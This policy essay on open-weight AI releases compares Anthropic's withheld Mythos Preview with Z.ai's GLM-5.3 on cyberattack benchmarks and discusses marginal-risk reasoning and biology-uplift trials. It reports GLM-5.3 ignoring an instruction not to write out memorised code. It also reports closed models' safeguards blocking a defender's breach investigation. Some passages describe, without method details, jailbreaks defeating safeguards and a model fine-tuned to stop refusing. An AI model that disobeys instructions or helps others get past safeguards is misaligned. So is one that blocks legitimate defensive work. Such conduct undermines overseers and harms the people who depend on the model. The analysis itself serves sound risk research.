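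R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for the *Nature* paper. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called this practice rare for an AI company. DeepSeek provided more detail about the training data and safety after the reviewers asked for it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that without this kind of openness it is very hard to judge whether such systems are risky. The results in the table above, including the unflattering ones, show some of what the public can learn this way.

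R1 was also cheap to use. When Sun and colleagues tested models on scientific tasks such as analysing data, R1 was among the best at balancing ability against cost. Its price advantage had gone by September 2025, when NIST reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But users benefit from the competition whichever company is cheaper.

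There is no good evidence that R1 did enough harm to outweigh these benefits. DeepSeek was careless about safety testing, but it is hard to argue that the release was a mistake or that it undid much protection OpenAI had provided by withholding the method.

### How a published method differs from published weights

R1's training method remained in use after its weights went out of date, which happened soon after release. In May 2026 *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) treated reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as a standard way to train a reasoning model, and by then many researchers had improved on DeepSeek's version. For example, *Reasoning Curriculum* drops both the reward for format and the penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Developers can use these versions without any files from DeepSeek.

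A published method is harder to contain than a model. Takedowns and licences can limit the use of weights to some extent, but they can't stop an engineer who has read a paper from using its method. Developers can also use a method to improve closed models, including ones they have chosen to withhold.

The main limit of a published method is that it needs a base model to work on. DeepSeek's early failures with small models suggest that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities that a strong base model already has. This was not much of an obstacle in 2025, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had all published strong base models. The weights and the method were more useful together than either would have been alone. If developers stopped publishing such models, a new method would help only the few companies able to train their own.

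Methods are also harder to withhold than weights. Nobody could have reconstructed o1's weights from OpenAI's announcement, but every competitor could learn from it that reinforcement learning on long reasoning was worth a serious attempt, and several had succeeded within months. EleutherAI had said much the same about the GPT-3 paper. A developer that wanted to keep such a method from others for longer would also have to hide the results, which is difficult if it wants to sell the model.

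## Anthropic's withheld Mythos model and Z.ai's GLM-5.3

The case of Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 fits the argument against open-weight releases more closely than any other recent one. Unlike OpenAI, which never gave a safety reason for withholding o1's training method, Anthropic said it kept Mythos off general sale because the model was so good at attacking software that it could do great damage in the wrong hands. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with many of the same abilities.

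### From April to August

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company expected many other models to acquire the same abilities and wanted defenders to have a head start. A rival's eventual release would therefore not by itself mean that the restraint had failed.

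| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners |
| By early June | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public, with safeguards (Fable 5); vetted defenders (Mythos 5) |
| 16 June | Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 | Anyone |
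| 14 August | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights | Selected security partners |
| 28 August | Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 | Anyone |

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to partners. OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 publicly, with safeguards that it ran on its own systems, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In late June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, more capable and more permissive. It beat Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

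### What Anthropic withheld

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets somebody do what the software should prevent. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs both, but a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it without building an exploit. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap forward in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits.

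AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding flaws, disputed how much of this was new. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company isolated the code containing flaws from Anthropic's announcement and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models detected Anthropic's main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion weights at a time. A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b identified the whole problem and Kimi K2 identified part of it, but Qwen3 32B, which had done very well on the first flaw, classified the code as robust.

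AISLE's test left out the search for the flawed code. A large program can contain hundreds of thousands of files, but these models saw only the few relevant lines, with some background on what the code did. Finding those lines may be the hardest part. Fort acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show open models could find and exploit the flaws unaided, but argues that cheap models can examine all the code, so they don't need to be good at guessing where to look.

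That answer depends on the models not raising too many false alarms. After AISLE published its results, Chase Brower gave one of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

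If a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain serious flaws, a model that catches all ten but wrongly flags a tenth of the others will produce 999 false alarms. Every warning has to be checked, though only about 1 per cent will be real. Fort argues that good surrounding software and expert staff can do this checking, and AISLE's record of more than 180 externally confirmed flaws supports him. But AISLE sells that software and expertise, so it has an interest in the view that the choice of model matters less.

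*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines the evidence from Project Glasswing, which is also ambiguous about how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than earlier models. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, but in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

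Mythos Preview's advance in building exploits was much clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models equal, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and tests that were too easy to show a difference. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the finished version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

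AISLE's results are consistent with this. Its small models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the approach Mythos Preview had used to get round the main technical obstacle. Some proposed alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Being able to build an exploit also helps a model find flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic therefore withheld mainly the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack with little human help. Much of the ability to recognise a flaw was already available to anyone who knew where to look.

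### What GLM-5.3 supplied

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, so all of its improvement came from further training. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the new cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise security tasks. Z.ai must therefore have expected some improvement, though perhaps not as much as it got.

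These are the scores Z.ai published.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, as labelled by Z.ai | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Press reports disagree about which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the scores of 83.8 and 78.0 to Mythos 5. Z.ai's page lists the same scores under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", and Axios also names Fable 5. "W/ fallback" presumably means that a weaker model took over when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. If that had happened often on ExploitBench, the score of 78.0 would probably have been closer to Opus 4.8's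 40. The score therefore seems to reflect what a Mythos-class model can do with little interference from safeguards, whichever name is correct.

GLM-5.3's lead over the Anthropic model on CyberGym means little. In that test, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 old software flaws and must crash the affected programs. The lead was about ten tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance, and Epoch AI considers the test close to its practical ceiling.

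ExploitBench is more useful. It tests a model on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web-page programs, and gives credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to a full attack. Z.ai's table does not include Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April, but CAISI had already tested it and reported a score of 57.2 per cent in July. In the same report, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. Kimi K3 scored 32 in a separate CAISI assessment. For the three models in both sets of results, Z.ai's figures are up to three points higher than CAISI's. Z.ai's score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 would thus be roughly 51 to 54 on CAISI's scale, slightly below Mythos Preview.

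GLM-5.3's results on the other tests are less impressive. On ExploitGym, which covers the Linux kernel and ordinary programs as well as the browser, it completed only ten more tasks than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold to the public. This comparison is rough because the time limits depend on assumptions about how fast each model runs.

Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a third test, in which the security company Irregular had the model attempt 13 attacks on simulated networks, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models. Because it never completed the other ten, its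 average success rate was at most 23 per cent. Epoch AI lists success rates on Irregular's test of 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Opus 4.8. If Irregular used the same scenarios each time, GLM-5.3 scored below Mythos Preview here too, and possibly below Opus 4.8.

These results suggest that GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at attacking one well-studied program, and closer to Opus 4.8 at a wider range of work. They do not support the claim that Z.ai had matched Anthropic's current best model. But GLM-5.3 was far ahead of any other model people could download. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its 17 September assessment, which Fasano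 and colleagues quote.

Irregular planted vulnerabilities in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped. The model repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models use memory in the same way, so this does not explain why GLM-5.3 did better or worse than they did, but all of these models may be worse at finding flaws in private or unfamiliar software than their scores suggest. Relying on memory is less of a limitation for attackers who use published flaws against people who haven't installed the fix, and Chmura expected such attacks to increase.

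### Two weeks of hardening

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a statement, reproduced by traeai, that acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same abilities help attackers and defenders. The company planned to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards while selected security partners evaluated it in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

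The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added three protections. One system screened risky requests, another monitored the model's work, and further training taught the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai wanted these measures to block attacks without obstructing people who were fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity or testing systems with permission. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

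CAISI's July report had shown that this distinction would be difficult. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step. Building an exploit can look like ordinary security work if the user states no malicious intent, so a model trained to refuse openly malicious requests will miss it.

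GLM-5.3 did no better on this kind of work. In Irregular's tests it refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic sells those Claude models in competition with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison and in persuading governments and customers that downloadable models are dangerous. Irregular's results make Anthropic's main finding credible, although they don't show how easily the model's refusals can be bypassed, because it never refused.

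Better refusals would have deterred only casual users, and Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. The delay could therefore make the model itself only slightly safer. It could help more by giving defenders time to fix their software, but two weeks is short for that, and only selected partners had access.

If practice on security tasks produced much of the improvement, Z.ai could have published the weights of a version without that training and kept the stronger one on its own service. That might not have been enough, since general programming training also improves security skills. But GLM-5.3's more than twofold improvement in building exploits came after GLM-5.2 was public, and Z.ai did not have to include it in the next open-weight release.

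Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this standing requirement with Z.ai's restraint in August, which lasted two weeks and ended before the danger did.

### What defenders gained

Z.ai argued that it should release the weights because defenders needed them. In its view, a few companies should not decide who gets the best defensive tools, and small security teams and open-source maintainers should have them too. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that its GLM models had found, including over 1,000 that it rated high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan maintainers' open-source projects for them.

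Z.ai's list of the flaws its models found shows that it was using them for defense, but it doesn't measure how much safer anyone is, because some entries may be wrong and others unrepaired. Most of the benefit Z.ai advertised did not require publishing the weights, since it could have run the scans on its own computers. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with a model they could not download.

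Hugging Face's experience is better evidence for open access. When the company was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators must often examine an attack in detail, which can look like preparing one. Safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will therefore sometimes stop defenders too, usually when they need help quickly.

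However, the incident does not settle whether Z.ai should have released GLM-5.3. The model that helped was its weaker predecessor, which was already public. Faster approval for defenders who need an unrestricted closed model would also have solved the problem. But small companies without connections might still struggle to get approval, and foreign companies might not trust an American supplier to keep providing access.

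GLM-5.3's greatest improvement over GLM-5.2 was in building exploits, the skill that attackers depend on most. Its scores for building exploits more than doubled, while its score on CyberGym's crash tests rose by only seven points. Fort argues that most defenders need to find, assess and repair flaws far more often than they need a finished exploit. Building exploits does help defenders confirm which warnings are real and decide what to repair first. But they must then write a repair and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit.

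### How much restraint was left to cancel

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, and its Hugging Face page records about 410,000 downloads in one month. The page lists 753 billion weights, almost twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, so few people can run the model at home. But the release made it permanently available to criminal groups and government agencies, because they can rent or buy the hardware and other developers have already published compressed versions that need less of it.

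Anthropic was also clearly holding something back for safety. It could have sold the model but instead supplied it to a limited group, partly at its own expense. Epoch AI's results show that the advance Anthropic described in building exploits was real, although the announcement was good publicity and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating.

By August, though, Anthropic was withholding less than it had in April, because Fable 5 was on general sale. GPT-5.5 was also public, and in CAISI's tests it scored well below Mythos Preview at developing exploits but above it on a set of hacking puzzles, by 70.5 to 65.6 per cent. CAISI ran the tests with the outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not count on the same help. Even so, closed developers had already given the public supervised access to much of what Anthropic had kept for its partners in the spring.

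The closed developers' remaining restraint was supervision, through Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, registration and account bans. GLM-5.3 offered somewhat weaker abilities with none of those obstacles. It therefore cancelled the part of their restraint that mattered most for misuse.

Other open-weight models would probably have reached the same level before long. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. GLM-5.3, which did not fully match Mythos Preview, appeared 143 days after it, near the early end of that range. Nathan Lambert, whom traeai quotes, called GLM-5.3 another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber abilities. The speed of Z.ai's progress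 supports that view. If two months of extra training could more than double GLM-5.2's scores at building exploits, another company with enough chips could have attempted something similar from the weights Z.ai had published in June.

That makes the release less important in the long run, but not harmless. Before 28 August, the best open-weight score in the table for developing exploits was Kimi K3's 32 per cent. Then anyone could download a model that scored 54 per cent. Even if a rival would have published something similar in November, attackers gained up to three months of unsupervised use.

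It is much harder to tell whether the release did more harm than good. None of these assessments traces a real attack to GLM-5.3, though one could have gone unnoticed. Attackers were already using open tools before the weights came out. In the week of the announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The best-documented benefit to a defender came from a different model, GLM-5.2.

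Z.ai's judgment is easier to criticise than the outcome. The company knew that its model could help attackers and that it would lose control of the weights, and it thought the danger serious enough to justify a delay. It gave a small group of defenders two weeks with the model, then published a version that refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. Waiting several months, and offering open-source projects free scanning in the meantime, would have preserved most of the benefits Z.ai cited for the release. Publishing so soon looks like a mistake even if Z.ai is right that open-source maintainers and small security teams should eventually have these tools.

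## Marginal risk: how much a release adds, and compared with what

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. Estimates of it depend on the baseline, the state of the world chosen for the comparison. GLM-5.3, for example, looks like a big step compared with earlier open-weight models but a small one compared with Mythos Preview. Many disagreements about whether a release was dangerous are partly about which baseline to use.

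### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure, which they adapted from computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
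4. Show what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An open model can write a convincing scam email, for example, but email filters can catch scams whether a person or a machine wrote them. An analyst who skipped the third step would overestimate the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had made the world more dangerous, not that the studies were wrong.

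They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts make such images on an ordinary laptop. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the added risk to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. But that judgment assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. The assumption was reasonable in early 2024 but is much weaker after GLM-5.3, which everyone outside a small group of partners received on the same day.

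The procedure covers only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits and can't assess dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves open what to do when evidence is missing. A study can miss an added risk that exists, so somebody has to decide whether the burden of proof falls on the developer or on its critics.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, in effect placed the burden of proof on critics of open release. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were asking more of developers, writing that to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release weights without first evaluating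 the risks, including those from modified copies. They still considered marginal risk one useful approach, but warned that it is complex to estimate and depends on the context.

### One model, four baselines

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, shows how much the choice of baseline matters, because the company tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

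They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker and using OpenAI's own training methods, they first produced a version that almost never refused and lost no general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and, with the help of a web browser, in biology. They did not publish the weights of any of these versions.

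For comparison, they tested three open-weight models: an updated DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by defeating o3's safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

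The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with browsing. It still fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

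Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so their comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The timing of the release also affected the result. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, and Kimi K2 matched the modified gpt-oss on one of OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few months earlier, the same model would probably have appeared to add more risk.

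The table gives a rough answer for biology under each baseline.

| Compared with | What gpt-oss added |
|---|---|
| No AI, only the internet and books | Uncertain; strong written answers, but no trial of whether the model helped people do the work |
| Existing open-weight models | Little |
| Closed models with working safeguards | Potentially a lot for people whom a closed service would refuse, since modified copies answer nearly as well as o3 |
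| Closed models whose safeguards have failed | Almost no extra ability, but freedom from monitoring and account bans |

OpenAI's study compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and with a closed model without safeguards, the two baselines that make a release look safest. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against a fixed capability threshold, which makes its decision to release the model easier to defend. A developer that relied only on comparisons with other models could justify releasing a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one was already available.

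The risk an open release adds depends partly on how often people get past the safeguards of closed models. Suppose that everyone who wants to misuse a model could run an open one. Publishing it would double the number with access to its abilities if half of them could already defeat the safeguards of an equally capable closed model, and multiply the number by ten if only one in ten could. Closed safeguards do often fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI got past those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks. But a closed developer can repair a weakness once it learns of it, and a long project may need many requests, each of which gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse.

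The distinction has become more important as open-weight models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new closed models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The safety non-profit SaferAI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. CAISI (2026) reached a similar estimate for hacking, placing GLM-5.2, released in June, level with Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2 was therefore probably close to the level of ability at which closed developers had thought extra safeguards necessary.

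GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks SaferAI set it. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, so the comparison between the two must rely on partial results or other tests. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Compared with a closed model with working safeguards, GLM-5.2 therefore added far more risk than its scores would suggest.

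Some of the answers it gave may have been harmless. The biology tasks were dual-use, so a scientist might have good reasons to ask for the same help, and constant refusals would make a model useless to many researchers. The dual-use tasks may also explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals, while CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. SaferAI tested what the model could do and whether it would comply. A different kind of study is needed to find out whether using such a model helps people get further in a laboratory.

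### From test scores to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

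Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the practical work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Judges who did not know each participant's group assessed the results.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which is no meaningful difference. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison is less reliable, because people who drop out of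 one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

The AI group also got further in general. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for later trials to test than as a result.

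The trial was too small to settle the main question, because so few people finished that it would more often than not have missed even a true doubling of the success rate. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects, so they were not quite typical of the general public and certainly not comparable to a trained team with money and several years to spend. The result is good evidence that the mid-2025 models used in the trial did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it puts no upper limit on the help that the much stronger models of late 2026 could give.

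Other trials have had different results. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks chosen to represent acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier trials had found little or no effect. Most such trials have tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work. They also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of experts at solving problems in written virology procedures, which makes it striking that models of that generation helped beginners so little in the laboratory.

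One reason for the gap is that a written test question describes the problem and supplies the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts matter, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to order the right things. Much laboratory skill is also physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it.

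Modest help with every step of a project can also add more than a lot of help with one step. Suppose a project has five steps, and a beginner has a 60 per cent chance of completing each, so the chance of finishing the project is about 8 per cent. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90 per cent, the chance of finishing rises only to 12 per cent. If it raises the chance at every step to 70 per cent, the chance of finishing more than doubles, to 17 per cent. A model can therefore score very well on one kind of question and add little to the chance of finishing a project. The small lead that Hong and colleagues found at nearly every step would be worrying if a larger trial confirmed it.

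Test scores can also make a model look safer than it is. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss as shipped scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version outscored the human experts.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can reduce the risk its release adds by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. The leading demonstration is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2025). Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, describe it as a success. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

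Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better on whole fields of science or engineering than on narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. A model can probably work out a narrow topic from related material. But filtering a whole field removes more useful knowledge. A model that knows little virology, for example, is also less useful to people developing vaccines. It is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

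OpenAI's failure with gpt-oss is only weak evidence against removing dangerous material from training data altogether. The company had roughly halved the amount of biological text in several of the model's training datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found gpt-oss no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the data evidently achieved little, but a model can still learn most of what is in a very large body of text by training on half of it.

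Even a thoroughly filtered model can use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search tool, which anyone running an open-weight model can connect. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI, discusses this gap (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Filtering should still help against beginners, who have to find the right documents and recognise their importance before they can give them to a model.

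Filtering also protects people only if other developers do it. A determined user can otherwise download an unfiltered model of the same strength, if one exists. A developer that judges its release only against existing open-weight models could therefore conclude that filtering is a waste of money, and the next developer could reason the same way.

### Ten small additions

Suppose each new release makes the best open-weight model 5 per cent more capable at something dangerous. After ten releases, the best model is 1.05^10 = 1.63 times as capable as at the start, yet each of the ten developers could truthfully say that its own release added little. A rule against any release that adds more than 10 per cent would have allowed all ten, while a rule that allowed no more than 25 per cent above the original model would have stopped the fifth.

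The figures are only an illustration, because harm does not rise smoothly with capability. Nine of the releases might make almost no difference while the tenth makes an attack feasible. If anything, this makes the problem worse, since a developer looking only at the latest 5 per cent has no particular reason to notice that this release is the one that makes the attack feasible.

This objection no longer comes only from critics of open release. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable, and they recommend that developers periodically review the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. The paper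 reviewed companies' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about this.

The shifting baseline also makes the reasoning circular. OpenAI could point to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba when it released gpt-oss. Once gpt-oss was public, those companies could point to it when releasing their next models. Each would be right about the latest comparison, but nobody would have had to justify the releases as a whole. Meta's old test of whether a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe had the same weakness.

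Using closed models as the baseline does not solve this. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. But the closed frontier keeps advancing, so a model that would have needed the strictest checks in April could qualify for lighter ones a year later. It would be just as dangerous as before unless people had strengthened their defences in the meantime.

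Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that total risk is very hard to measure, because the worst outcomes are rare and there is little data on them, whereas anyone can compare two models on the same test. Benefits can also accumulate. If ten releases make attackers 63 per cent more capable, they may do the same for people developing vaccines or repairing software. This argument is weaker in biology, where a study cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that attackers currently have the advantage.

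A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Once the best open-weight model is above the limit, the rule would block every later model of that strength, including ones almost identical to what people can already download. Blocking those would sacrifice their benefits and protect hardly anyone. A sensible developer would therefore compare a new model with current models, to see what releasing it would change, and with a fixed baseline, to see whether total risk has become too high.

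The most common reply is that one developer's refusal changes nothing if others will release anyway. An angry forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects this kind of reasoning as an excuse. Its example is a laboratory whose carelessness creates a 1 per cent chance every month of starting a pandemic. Most people would not think better of the laboratory if they learned that others were just as careless.

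Both sides can feel they are right because of how the probabilities combine. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* suggested that if there are only three to ten leading developers, each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. The post's author replied with an example of three developers who are each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. If each is instead independently 80 per cent likely to publish a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 99.2 per cent, and it falls only to 96 per cent if one of them withdraws. Each developer can therefore say that its own restraint would lower the risk by about three percentage points, although restraint by all three would remove it.

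So the reply is often correct as a description of one company's options, but it does not make the outcome acceptable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure in that owner's mine. Courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable.

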